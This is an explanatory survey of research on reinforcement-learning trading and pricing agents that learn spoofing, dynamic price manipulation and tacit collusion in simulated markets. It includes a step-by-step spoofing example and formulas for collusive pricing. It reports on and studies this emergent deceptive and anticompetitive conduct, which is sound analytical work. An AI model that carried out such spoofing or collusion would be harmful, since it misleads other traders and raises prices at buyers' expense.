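# Trading and pricing agents that learn spoofing and tacit collusion

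## Order books, price competition and Q-learning

A trading agent is a program that buys and sells on an exchange, and a pricing agent is a program that sets the price of a product. Developers can train either one by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually favours those that earned more. In simulated markets, this has led to conduct that nobody wrote into the program. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, rewarded a stock-trading agent for profit and found that it had learned spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, rewarded two competing sellers for profit, and the pair settled on prices well above the competitive level without exchanging messages.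 This is tacit collusion, which means keeping prices or profits above the competitive level without agreement or communication.

Both results come from small artificial markets, and much of the argument about them depends on details of how those markets and the learning rule work.

### The limit order book

A limit order book is the list of unfilled buy and sell orders at an exchange, each with a price and a quantity. Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Limit order books*, put the share of the world's financial markets that use one at more than half. A very small book, with made-up figures, might look like this:

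| Side | Price (dollars) | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10.03 | 400 |
| Sell | 10.02 | 300 |
| Buy | 10.00 | 200 |
| Buy | 9.99 | 300 |
| Buy | 9.98 | 500 |

The best bid is the highest price at which anyone offers to buy, here 10.00. The best ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, here 10.02. Depth is the number of shares waiting at a given price, here 200 at the best bid.

To sell 400 shares immediately, a trader submits a market order. The order fills the bids for 200 shares at 10.00, then sells 200 more at 9.99, and the best bid drops to 9.99. A trader willing to wait submits a limit order instead, such as a bid for 100 shares at 10.01, which joins the book and becomes the new best bid. Among orders at the same price, the earliest executes first, a rule that *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) calls price-time priority.

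The owner of an unfilled order can also cancel it. If the buyers at 10.00 withdraw their 200 shares, the best bid falls to 9.99 without a trade. Traders still use the book for forecasting, even though its orders can be cancelled, because it carries information about where the price will go next. One common signal is the imbalance at the best prices. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) defines it as the volume at the best bid minus the volume at the best ask, divided by the sum of the two. In the table it is (200 − 300)/500 = −0.2, which weakly suggests that the next price move will be down.

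### One spoof, step by step

Before training any agent, Byrd wrote a spoofing program by hand to check that the tactic worked in the simulated market. With the order book above, the program would take the following steps.

1. Buy 100 shares at 10.02, which leaves 200 on offer at that price.
2. Place limit orders to buy 5,000 shares at 9.99, one cent under the best bid.
3. Wait. Traders who forecast from the book see heavy demand, buy up the shares on offer and raise their own bids, let us suppose to 10.05.
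4. While the price climbs, cancel the large orders and enter them again higher up, always close behind the best bid and never at it.
5. Sell the 100 shares at 10.05 and cancel the large orders.

The profit is 3 dollars before fees. It comes from the traders who bid 10.05 on the strength of demand that has now disappeared.

The large orders sit below the best bid because, as Fabre and Challet point out, an order at the best price is dangerous for a spoofer. Any program looking to sell a large holding may fill it. One cent lower, a seller must first exhaust the 200 shares at 10.00, but that is little protection, and a spoofer whose orders fill owns 5,000 unwanted shares. Moving further down the book reduces the risk, and Fabre and Challet describe spoofers as choosing the distance that gives the most effect on the price for the least chance of a fill.

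The placement of the spoof order also determines which traders it can fool. After step 1, the best bid and best ask each have 200 shares, so the imbalance at the best prices is zero. It stays zero after step 2 because the 5,000 shares are not at the best price, so a trader who watches only the best prices sees no change. A trader who adds up the volume at the two best prices on each side sees the buyers' share rise from 500 out of 1,100 shares (45 percent) to 5,500 out of 6,100 (90 percent). This kind of spoofing therefore works only on traders who look further into the book, which in other settings is the more sophisticated approach.

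Honest traders also routinely take every step in a spoof. Byrd illustrates this by rearranging the same purchases, bids, cancellations and sales into a sequence that no longer makes sense as a spoof. The American statute defines spoofing by the intent to cancel, which can't be determined from any single order.

Spoofing is one form of price manipulation, which means profiting by moving or distorting a price, but some manipulation needs no cancelled orders. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) models a market in which the effect of a trade on the price grows much more slowly than the trade's size. Buying ten shares one at a time raises the price by ten units, while selling all ten at once lowers it by only about 1.3. A trader can therefore profit by buying slowly and selling quickly, ending with no shares, as long as the trades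 are small enough to keep their costs down. A learning agent with no model of the market found profitable round trips of this kind when random price movements were moderate. When those movements were large, neither the agent nor a conventional statistical method found any.

### Two sellers and a demand formula

The pricing experiments use a different and simpler market, with no order book. Two firms sell similar products. Each unit costs its maker 1, both firms name a price at the same moment, buyers respond, and the next round begins. Economists know this as Bertrand competition, and Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, describe the version below as the standard benchmark in research on algorithmic collusion. Seller i sells the quantity

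q_i = e^((a − p_i)/μ) / ( Σ_j e^((a − p_j)/μ) + e^(a0/μ) )

with a = 2, μ = 0.25 and a0 = 0, and earns a profit of (p_i − 1) × q_i.

The quantity q_i is a fraction of all potential buyers. The number a is the quality of the product, so a − p_i is what a buyer gets from it after paying. The last term in the denominator stands for buying nothing. The number μ measures how different the two products seem to buyers: with μ near zero the slightly cheaper seller would take everyone, whereas at 0.25 a lower price wins a larger part of the market and the rival keeps the rest. (Notation varies here. Nisan and Zerah use the same letter for the inverse of this number.)

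Suppose first that each seller cares only about the current round. Raising the price a little earns more on every unit sold, but drives buyers away at the rate q_i(1 − q_i)/μ, and each lost buyer was worth p_i − 1. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) sets the gain equal to the loss and obtains

p = 1 + μ/(1 − q).

When both sellers satisfy this equation, neither can earn more by changing only its own price. The solution, about 1.473, is the competitive price, and any higher price is supracompetitive. At the competitive price, each seller serves 47.1 percent of buyers and earns about 0.22 a round.

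Now let one owner control both products. A buyer who switches from one product to the other is no longer a loss, and only those who stop buying altogether count against a price rise. The condition becomes

p = 1 + μ/(1 − 2q),

and the solution is the monopoly price, about 1.925. Each product now sells to 36.5 percent of buyers and earns about 0.34. The extra profit comes at the buyers' expense: at the competitive price about 6 percent of them go without, and at the monopoly price 27 percent do.

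Two independent sellers would both prefer a profit of 0.34 to 0.22, but the high price is hard to sustain. If one charges 1.925, the other does best in that round by charging about 1.66, which earns it 0.41 and leaves the first with 0.20. Both sellers have this incentive, and a sequence of such cuts brings the price back down to 1.473. When two programs do keep their prices high, there are two broad explanations: they may not have learned that a cut would be profitable, or a cut may be unprofitable because of how the rival would respond in later rounds. Calvano and colleagues raise this question about their own results.

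### Two measures of how high prices are

Researchers place an outcome on a scale between the two benchmarks. The collusion index does this for prices:

collusion index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

Profit gain is the same formula with profits in place of prices. On both scales 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly.

Banerjee (2023), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, trained sellers in this market and measured an average price of 1.6461. The collusion index is (1.6461 − 1.4729)/(1.9250 − 1.4729), or 0.38. If both sellers charge that price, each earns 0.288, and the profit gain is (0.288 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223), or 0.57. The profit gain is higher than the collusion index because joint profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out as the price nears the monopoly level.

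| Price charged by both sellers | Profit of each | Collusion index | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.646 | 0.288 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 1.775 | 0.322 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1 | 1 |

The difference matters when comparing studies. Calvano and colleagues report an average profit gain of 0.85 at the learning settings they examine most closely. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and report a mean collusion index, which is price-based, of 0.67. This corresponds to an average price of 1.775. By the demand formula, two sellers who both charge that price have a profit gain of 0.87, so the replication is very close to the original. The same name can also refer to different measures. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated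 Games* (2026) uses "collusion index" for the measure based on profits.

A small positive profit gain may not indicate collusion. The sellers in these experiments choose from 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97, and the exact competitive price is not among them. Calvano and colleagues note that two sellers who settle on the nearest price above it already show a profit gain of about 12 percent without any collusion.

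A high value also does not show what keeps the price up. Many economists use the word collusion only for prices sustained by a reward-punishment scheme, a strategy that responds to a departure from the high price with a price war, making the departure unprofitable. Tacit collusion, in the broader sense used here, requires only the high price.

### Q-learning

Byrd's trader and the sellers of Calvano and colleagues both use Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table with a row for every state, or situation it can distinguish, and a column for every action. Each cell holds an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. In the pricing experiment, the state is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells.

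After each round the program revises one cell, the one for the action it has just taken:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (reward + δ × best Q in the next state).

The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and the discount factor δ sets how much the next round counts relative to this one. The pricing experiment uses α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. If the cell holds 5.0, the seller earns 0.34, and the best cell in the row for the new state holds 5.2, the experience implies a value of 0.34 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 5.28. The program moves the entry 15 percent of the way there, to 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × 5.28 = 5.042. For comparison, earning the competitive profit for ever is worth 0.223/0.05 ≈ 4.5, and earning the monopoly profit for ever about 6.7.

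The term for the next state lets such a program pass up an immediate gain. The seller in the earlier example can cut its price from 1.925 to 1.66 and earn 0.41 instead of 0.34, a gain of 0.07 now. The cut still loses overall if it leads to a state worth about 0.08 less than the state that would follow without the cut, a difference of little more than 1 percent on a scale where values run to 6.7. Nisan and Zerah see this as the reason Q-learners can keep prices high while many simpler learning rules, which judge an action by its immediate payoff, provably cannot.

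The program's table has useful estimates only for actions it has tried, so the program must explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn their value. In the pricing experiment, the seller picks a random price with probability ε and otherwise picks the price with the highest entry in the current row. The probability starts at 1 and shrinks as ε = e^(−βt), where t counts the rounds. With β = 0.000004, a value that Calvano and colleagues examine closely, the seller still chooses randomly two thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds, but less than 2 percent of the time after a million. Byrd preferred a rule that gives every action some chance but favours those with higher entries, because it settled down after fewer simulated days.

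Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning reaches the best possible policy for a single learner in an environment with fixed rules, provided among other things that it keeps trying every action in every state. The proof does not carry over to two learners, because each seller is estimating a quantity that the other's learning changes. For example, the cell for charging 1.925 after a round in which both sellers charged 1.925 yields 0.34 if the rival stays at that price and 0.20 if the rival tries 1.66. How often each happens depends on how much the rival is still exploring and on the values in its own table, and both keep changing. There is no guarantee that the two sellers will settle, or that if they do, each will be doing its best against the other, so researchers have to check both afterwards.

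Q-learning is also slow because it corrects one cell of its table at a time, and the pricing experiments typically run for hundreds of thousands of rounds or more. Calvano and colleagues chose it because it has few settings, each with a clear economic meaning, and because more powerful systems share its basic design. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread or important in actual pricing. Some newer experiments, including Banerjee's, replace the table with a neural network that estimates the same values.

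### Why these count as bounded tasks

A bounded task has a fixed set of actions, a limited horizon and a narrow reward. One hope in AI safety is that systems built for such tasks will have little reason to influence anything outside them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report on the design of advanced AI, Drexler (2019) describes services that deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", and argues that optimising a system for objectives limited in space, time and scope tends to reduce unintended effects.

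The two markets fit the description well, though not perfectly:

| | Byrd's trader | Sellers of Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Buy at once, bid just below the market, renew that bid, cancel, sell, do nothing | One of 15 prices |
| State | Up to seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it holds shares or has unfilled orders | Both prices from the previous round |
| Reward | Gain or loss when it sells, less a small fee for each request to the exchange | Profit in the round |
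| Horizon | Simulated trading days | No fixed end; each later round counts 5 percent less |

The horizon of the pricing game is the weakest fit. The game has no last round, so only the discount limits how far ahead a seller's estimates reach. Still, a profit 100 rounds away carries only about 0.6 percent of the weight of the same profit today.

Neither reward includes a term for what happens to anyone else, although both tasks involve other actors throughout. The trader's reward depends on the price at which it can sell, which depends on bids from the background traders, simulated participants that follow fixed rules. Some of them base their bids on a forecast drawn from the order book, which the trader can change. The trader can therefore influence the forecast, and its profit depends on it. This forecast is as close to a belief as anything in the simulation, but it is not among the seven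 facts in the trader's state. The program only has to learn that selling is more profitable some time after a large bid.

In the pricing game, a fixed formula represents the buyers, so they cannot be misled, and the variable that matters to a seller is its rival's behaviour. The rival's last price is part of the state, its current price affects the seller's profit through the demand formula, and its future prices determine the value of the next state. The rival sets its prices using a table that it filled in while playing against this same seller, so each seller's past choices have helped to shape the behaviour it now faces.

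## Theory of when manipulation pays

A learning program that works well learns the most profitable policy. Whether it will manipulate a market therefore depends first on whether manipulation is the most profitable policy there, which researchers can work out without training a program. They have done this for spoofing, which is profitable only if other traders react to displayed orders, and for trading that itself moves the price.

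### A market maker with no spoofing action

A market maker is a trader who keeps orders on both sides of the book and earns the spread, the gap between the best bid and the best ask. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, derive the best policy for a market maker that leaves its decisions to a learning algorithm. At each step the algorithm sees its inventory, meaning the number of shares it holds (negative if it has sold shares it does not own), and the tilt of the book. The book is buy-heavy if the best bid has more than twice as many shares as the best ask, sell-heavy in the reverse case, and neutral in between. The algorithm can then

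- place a limit order for one share at the best bid or the best ask,
- place a large limit order at either price, which expires before the next step,
- buy or sell one share at once with a market order, or
- do nothing.

Its reward for the step is

reward = change in wealth − c × (inventory)²,

where c measures aversion to inventory risk. The price is equally likely to rise or fall, so shares bring no expected gain, only the penalty, and the best inventory to hold is zero.

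No single action on this list is a spoof. Cartea and colleagues count spoofing only when the algorithm places a large order on one side and, one step later, an order on the other side. The sequence can pay because an order's chance of filling depends on the tilt of the book, and because a large order changes the tilt at the next step. (They argue that the tilt outlasts the order itself because other traders add orders on the same side, with a delay.) For Amazon's shares on Nasdaq in April 2023, they estimate these chances of a fill within one second:

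| | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell at the best ask | 10.1% | 12.3% | 19.0% |
| Bid at the best bid | 17.7% | 12.3% | 10.4% |

Suppose the algorithm holds two Amazon shares, the book is sell-heavy and the spread is one cent. A limit order that fills earns half the spread, measured from the midpoint. An offer to sell has a 10.1 percent chance of filling, so it is worth 0.101 × 0.5 = 0.050 cents, and a fill would bring inventory closer to zero. A bid has a 17.7 percent chance, so it is worth 0.177 × 0.5 = 0.088 cents, but a fill would take inventory to three. A large bid earns no more than a small one from its own fill, since the model lets at most one share of a large order trade. But the large bid also makes the book buy-heavy, which raises an offer's chance of filling in the next second to 19.0 percent. The extra size serves only to attract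 buyers for the shares the algorithm is about to offer.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on c. If the bid fills, the penalty rises from 4c to 9c, and if an offer to sell fills, it drops from 4c to c. Counting only the first second, the bid is better when c is below about 0.03 cents. The full calculation also includes the benefit of the tilt and the penalty on the extra share until the algorithm sells it, but a lower c still favors the bid. Spoofing risks leaving a market maker with unwanted shares, so one that is less averse to holding them will spoof in more situations. Cartea and colleagues prove that above a certain level of aversion, an algorithm with inventory to unload never spoofs. They also prove that spoofing disappears as the spread shrinks to zero, because a market order then costs nothing, so there is no reason to wait for a limit order to fill.

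Their testable conditions involve only the fill probabilities:

1. In a buy-heavy book, an offer to sell is more likely to fill than a bid.
2. In a sell-heavy book, a bid is more likely to fill than an offer to sell.

The conditions also require the chances to move steadily with the tilt, as they do in the Amazon table. For an algorithm with shares to sell in a sell-heavy book, a large bid is an attractive opening move because bids have good chances there. Once the book is buy-heavy, offers have good chances, so selling is the best way to continue. When the conditions hold and large orders tilt the book, spoofing is the best policy for some range of c. Within that range, any algorithm that finds the best policy will spoof, including Q-learning, which is guaranteed to find it as a single learner in a fixed environment. The theorem does not give the width of that range.

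The market maker can place the large bid for either of two reasons. It may want to return its inventory to the target, in which case it hopes that the bid will not fill. Or it may want to complete a round trip with limit orders, in which case it hopes that the bid will fill, so that it buys a share at the lower price and the tilt then helps it sell at the higher one. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) calls only the first case spoofing, since a spoof is usually understood as an order that the trader does not want to fill, and calls the second manipulation for a round trip. At five-second steps, with two shares in hand and a sell-heavy book, manipulation in Amazon paid only for the round trip, whereas in Cisco it could pay for either reason, depending on c.

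### The check against Nasdaq data

Cartea and colleagues estimated the fill probabilities by adding hypothetical one-share orders to the back of the queue in real order data and checking whether each would have traded. Both conditions held for all six stocks in the sample (Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla) at time steps of five seconds, one second and half a second.

This is good evidence that the incentive exists under the model's assumptions, but some of them favor the spoofer. The data show how traders behaved when the book was tilted, presumably in most cases by people who really wanted to trade. The model assumes that a spoof order has the same effect and, in its basic version, that the order tilts the book every time. When Cartea and colleagues let the order sometimes fail to tilt the book, the conditions for most of the stocks still held at failure rates of up to somewhere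 between 20 and 50 percent. For Cisco and Intel, the limit was only 4 to 20 percent, depending on the length of the step.

Those two stocks also have by far the longest queues. With average queues, making the book buy-heavy takes about 125 extra shares in Microsoft and about 2,000 in Cisco. A real spoofer in Cisco would risk having to buy all 2,000, whereas the spoofer in the model risks buying only one. García Arenas (2025) develops the model further in a doctoral thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, and finds that manipulation can still be optimal when two shares can trade, though that is still far fewer than 2,000.

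### Two market makers at once

Cartea and colleagues also put two such algorithms in the same market, one ten times as averse to inventory risk as the other. Each observes the tilt of the book and its own inventory, but not the other's inventory. If one places a large bid while the other places a large offer, their effects on the tilt cancel out.

In the Cisco market with half-second steps, one algorithm started with four shares to sell and the other with four to buy. When each had worked out its policy as if it were alone, they spoofed about 21 and 20 times in 50 steps, and about 4.5 percent of their large orders cancelled out. Both then continued Q-learning in the same market until their policies stopped changing. Afterwards, the more averse algorithm did not spoof at all, having learned to wait for the tilt its rival created and trade on that. The rival spoofed about 14 times, and no large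 orders cancelled out. When both started with no inventory, they continued to spoof often, 33 and 40 times in 50 steps, and each used the other's tilts. Like the sellers of Calvano and colleagues, the algorithms coordinated without communicating, although here coordination could mean less spoofing as well as more.

### What the modeller supplies

An older model shows more clearly how much such a result depends on its assumptions. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, represent an investor in a rising market as a piece on a small grid. Each square is a portfolio, and the goal is to reach the square with the most contracts. A blocked square stands for a contract that nobody is willing to sell. The investor can move by honest trades or by "manipulative" ones, which shift the block out of the way. The researchers therefore assumed that the investor could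 spoof and that spoofing would work. They used the known rules of the grid to compute when the investor should spoof, with no learning from experience in a market.

When honest and manipulative trades cost the same, spoofing was optimal in most squares, though often tied with an honest trade. From the square next to the block, the spoofer reached the goal in two moves and the honest investor in four. When the cost of every manipulative trade rose from 1 to 4.53, as it would with a fine, only honest trades were optimal. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective. Even when it shifted the block only one time in ten, it remained optimal in some squares, mostly those where an honest trade in the same direction would also have gone through.

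The model of Cartea and colleagues goes further because its algorithm has to put the sequence together itself. But they supplied a large order that always expires within one step, along with its effect on other traders, so the algorithm has to learn only that the two kinds of order work well one after the other.

### Trading that moves the price

Dynamic arbitrage exists if a trader can buy and sell over time, end with no shares, and make a positive expected profit purely from the effect of its own trades on the price. Tsaknaki and colleagues take this definition from Huberman and Stanzl (2004).

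Permanent price impact is the change in the market price that remains after a trade. Temporary price impact is an extra cost on the trade itself and doesn't affect later prices. For example, suppose a share starts at 100 dollars and the temporary cost per share, in dollars, is half the number of shares in the trade. The trader buys one share in each of eight steps, then sells four shares in each of the next two.

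Each purchase raises the price by 1 dollar. The trader pays half a dollar above the current price each time, so the eight shares cost 100.50, 101.50 and so on up to 107.50, or 832 in total. The price is now 108. A sale of four shares would lower it by 4 if permanent impact is linear, and by 2 if it follows the square root of the trade's size.

| | Linear impact | Square-root impact |
|---|---|---|
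| First sale of four shares | 4 × (108 − 2) = 424 | 4 × (108 − 2) = 424 |
| Price afterwards | 108 − 4 = 104 | 108 − 2 = 106 |
| Second sale of four shares | 4 × (104 − 2) = 408 | 4 × (106 − 2) = 416 |
| Total received | 832 | 840 |
| Gain after paying 832 | 0 | 8 |
| Final price | 100 | 104 |

In the linear case, the price depends only on how many shares the trader holds, and every trade takes place halfway between the prices before and after it. Selling retraces the path of buying, so with these numbers no round trip can gain or lose money. With square-root impact, eight small purchases raise the price by 8 and two larger sales lower it by only 4, so the second batch of shares sells for more.

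The gain is limited because the temporary cost grows with the square of the trade's size, while the benefit grows more slowly. If the trader doubles every trade, the gain of 8 becomes a loss of 0.80. A learning agent therefore has to find both the right pattern and a suitable size.

### Can an agent find it in noisy data?

Real prices also move for reasons unrelated to the trader, which obscures the effect of any one trade. To see how much this matters, Tsaknaki and colleagues compared their learning agent with a statistician who already knew the correct form of the model. In their market, each episode has 21 steps, and permanent impact scales with trade size to the power 0.1.

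The agent uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for tasks where the action can be any number in a range. A Q-table would need a column for every possible trade size, so DDPG uses two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor takes the current inventory, time and price and outputs a trade. The critic estimates the total future reward from that trade, as a Q-table would in the simpler method. During training, the program adds random noise to the actor's trades to explore alternatives, and stores the results. It then uses random samples of this experience to correct the critic, and adjusts the actor towards trades for which the critic estimates a higher reward. Training lasted 500 episodes.

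The statistical method started with the correct equations but had to estimate their three impact parameters from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. It then computed the best round trip for those estimates, and each resulting strategy was tested in 1,000 new simulations. The table shows average profit per round trip in units of 0.0001. Volatility is the typical size of the random price movement in one step.

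| Method | Volatility 0.0168 | Volatility 0.0030 | Volatility 0.0020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy found with the true parameters | 48 | 25 | 23* |
| Best strategy with one buying speed and one selling speed, true parameters | 32 | 14 | 13* |
| Parameters estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Parameters estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| DDPG agent, 500 episodes | 11 | 5* | 5* |

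An asterisk marks a profit that differs from zero at the 5 percent level. For the estimated strategies, Tsaknaki and colleagues instead repeated the whole procedure 100 times, because the outcome varied so much with the sample.

At high volatility, even the true parameters gave no reliable profit. At middle volatility, the agent made a small profit that was distinguishable from zero. The method that first estimates the parameters lost heavily with 500 orders and roughly broke even with 5,000. With 5,000 orders, its result differed from zero in 5 of the 100 repetitions, about what chance would produce. The exponent was hard to estimate. Its true value was 0.1, but the estimate at middle volatility was 0.79 from 500 orders and 0.48 from 5,000, and a strategy that is optimal for inaccurate estimates can do very badly under the true parameters. At low volatility, the method with 5,000 orders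 estimated the parameters well enough to earn more than twice as much as the agent.

The high level is the realistic one, because Tsaknaki and colleagues derived it from the volatility of Microsoft's shares in April 2018. The levels at which the agent succeeded are less than a fifth as high.

The agent also discovered only part of its strategy itself. It bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last, but the rules force it to end with no shares, and the printed reward formula adds the value of shares bought where a profit formula would subtract it. Tsaknaki and colleagues trace the buying to this formula, and when they reversed the sign, the agent sold first. The set-up therefore produced much of the pattern, and the agent mainly had to find a profitable size. It did that well, earning about 0.0005, which by their equations is the most it could earn by buying at a constant speed for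 20 steps and selling in one. Spreading the sale over the last few steps would have earned about twice as much.

### Traders who stop being fooled

All of these models hold the rest of the market fixed. In the worked example with square-root impact, the price ends at 104 although the trader holds nothing and there has been no news about the company. Other traders who recognised the pattern would have reason to sell. If their sales lowered the price by just 1 dollar before the manipulator began to sell, the eight shares would bring in 832 dollars and the gain would disappear. Tsaknaki and colleagues leave markets with several strategic traders, and impact that fades over time, to future work.

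The same objection applies to spoofing, which depends on traders responding to imbalances in the order book. The more often those imbalances are false, the less reason traders have to respond to them, and if they ignored them, a large bid would no longer make a sell order more likely to fill. García Arenas accepts that fill probabilities may change as other participants adapt to the algorithm, and may or may not settle. He answers that anyone can test the conditions again with the new probabilities.

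However, spoofing can continue even after traders adapt to it. He cites a model by Williams and Skrzypacz in which spoofing persists in equilibrium, where every trader is already responding as well as possible to the others. A trader who ignored the order book would lose the information in its honest orders. In that model, the spoofer keeps profiting, while spreads widen and prices become more volatile and take longer to reflect new information.

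## Theory of how independent sellers reach high prices

In the pricing game, a seller's rival can adapt too. The traditional explanation for high prices is that the rival would respond to a price cut with a price war. Research on learning programs has added other explanations. The sellers may misjudge what a cut would earn, or one seller's pricing rule may make a high price the most profitable choice for the other.

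### The threat of a price war

A trigger strategy keeps the price high until somebody undercuts. In the version that James Friedman analysed in 1971, the sellers then charge the competitive price for ever. With discount factor δ and the profits of the standard market (0.3375 a round at the monopoly price, 0.4117 for the best undercut and 0.2229 at the competitive price), keeping the price high is worth 0.3375/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 0.4117 + δ × 0.2229/(1 − δ). The high price is worth more when

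δ > (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39.

Calvano and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95, at which keeping the price high is worth 6.75 and undercutting is worth 4.65. Lower collusive prices are even easier to sustain. If both sellers charge 1.775, the average in the replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the minimum discount factor needed falls to about 0.24.

The price war doesn't have to last forever. At δ = 0.95, a single round of competitive pricing costs the undercutter 0.95 × (0.3375 − 0.2229) = 0.109, which is more than the 0.074 it gained. Dilip Abreu worked out in 1988 how to calibrate such punishments. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain that in his penal codes, any departure from the plan restarts the punishment, including a refusal to carry it out. This rule matters when the war pushes prices below the competitive level. Such a war hurts the undercutter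 more, but each seller would earn more during it by raising its own price, and the threat of a restart deters them from doing so.

These strategies assume that sellers can see each other's prices, but Green and Porter (1984) considered sellers who can't. In the standard market, an undercut reduces the other seller's share from 36 to 22 percent of buyers, but a slump in demand might do the same, so a seller who loses sales can't tell which happened. The sellers can still sustain a high price by starting a price war of limited length whenever sales fall far enough. Price wars then break out from time to time even though nobody has undercut, and the sellers have to go through with them because otherwise a real undercut would go unpunished.

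### Whether learners find these strategies

A seller can follow Friedman's strategy by remembering only the previous round's prices. It charges 1.925 if both sellers charged 1.925 in that round, and 1.473 otherwise. The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study observe these prices, so their tables could hold this rule, but that doesn't mean Q-learning would learn it.

The folk theorem, a central result about repeated games, states that sufficiently patient players who observe each other can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the standard market with the experiment's 15 prices, these outcomes include any equal profit from just over 0.20 to 0.34 a round, so the theorem is consistent with both competition and monopoly. *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria,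 2025) points out that the theorem does not establish whether learning programs will find any of the strategies that sustain these outcomes.

Recent theorems partly explain how independent sellers reach high prices. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) study Q-learners that remember a limited number of rounds, focusing on strict equilibria, in which a player who deviates alone is always worse off. If the learners' Q-values start close enough to the values for such an equilibrium, and the learning steps are small enough, then with high probability their preferred actions never leave it. For patient players with enough memory, these equilibria cover almost all the outcomes in the folk theorem. Clemens Possnig, a co-author, had earlier studied where learners that react to each other's past behaviour can settle. In *Algorithmic collusion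 and a folk theorem from learning with bounded rationality*, Cartea, Chang and colleagues (2026) prove a folk theorem for a different learning rule, in which players respond, with some mistakes, to what they have seen the others do. Their theorem also requires enough memory and patience, and it applies to potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gain from changing its own action.

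Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' theorem does not fully support their conclusion that collusion is an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning. Learners that start close to an equilibrium have little left to learn, and it is not known how close they must start to reach it. The theorem also applies to competitive pricing when the competitive price is the only best reply to itself, because competitive pricing is then a strict equilibrium. It also assumes that learning steps shrink with experience, whereas Calvano and colleagues keep theirs fixed.

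*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* uses Abreu's framework to design a penalty that, when added to the reward during training, provably removes resting points sustained by punishment. The penalty substantially reduced collusion between simulated Q-learners. This is some evidence that punishment helped sustain their collusion, although the penalty could also have reduced it by disturbing the learning in other ways.

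### Estimates that rise and fall together

High prices can also arise between learners that cannot punish because they have no memory of past prices. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. One of their examples is a market with two sellers, no costs and two possible prices, 0.5 and 2. Buyers purchase 3 units minus the lowest price, all from the cheaper seller, and split evenly if the prices are equal. The profits are:

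| | Rival charges 0.5 | Rival charges 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| Charge 2 | 0 | 1 |

The low price earns more whatever the rival does. Suppose each seller is a Q-learner that keeps one estimate per price, gives no weight to future rounds, has a learning rate of 0.1 and only occasionally picks a price at random. The following table starts with both sellers at the high price, after each has tried the low price a few times. It shows the estimates after each round, first for the price of 0.5 and then for the price of 2.

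| Round | A charges | B charges | A's estimates | B's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.881 / 1.000 | 0.918 / 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.5 (trial) | 2 | 0.918 / 1.000 | 0.918 / 0.900 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.918 / 0.900 | 0.951 / 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.889 / 0.900 | 0.919 / 0.900 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.889 / 0.810 | 0.952 / 0.900 |
| 5–6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.839 / 0.810 | 0.890 / 0.900 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.880 / 0.810 | 0.890 / 0.810 |
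| 8–11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.792 / 0.810 | 0.799 / 0.810 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 0.792 / 0.829 | 0.799 / 0.829 |

When A tries the low price of 0.5 in round 1, B sells nothing and comes to prefer the low price. A soon prefers it too. Once both charge 0.5, each earns only 0.625, so their estimates for the low price fall together. Their estimates for the high price of 2 barely change, because neither is charging it. After round 11 both sellers have a higher estimate for the high price, so both return to it in the same round. Their estimates for the high price then climb back towards 1, while further trials of the low price against a rival charging 2 raise the estimates for the low price until the cycle repeats.

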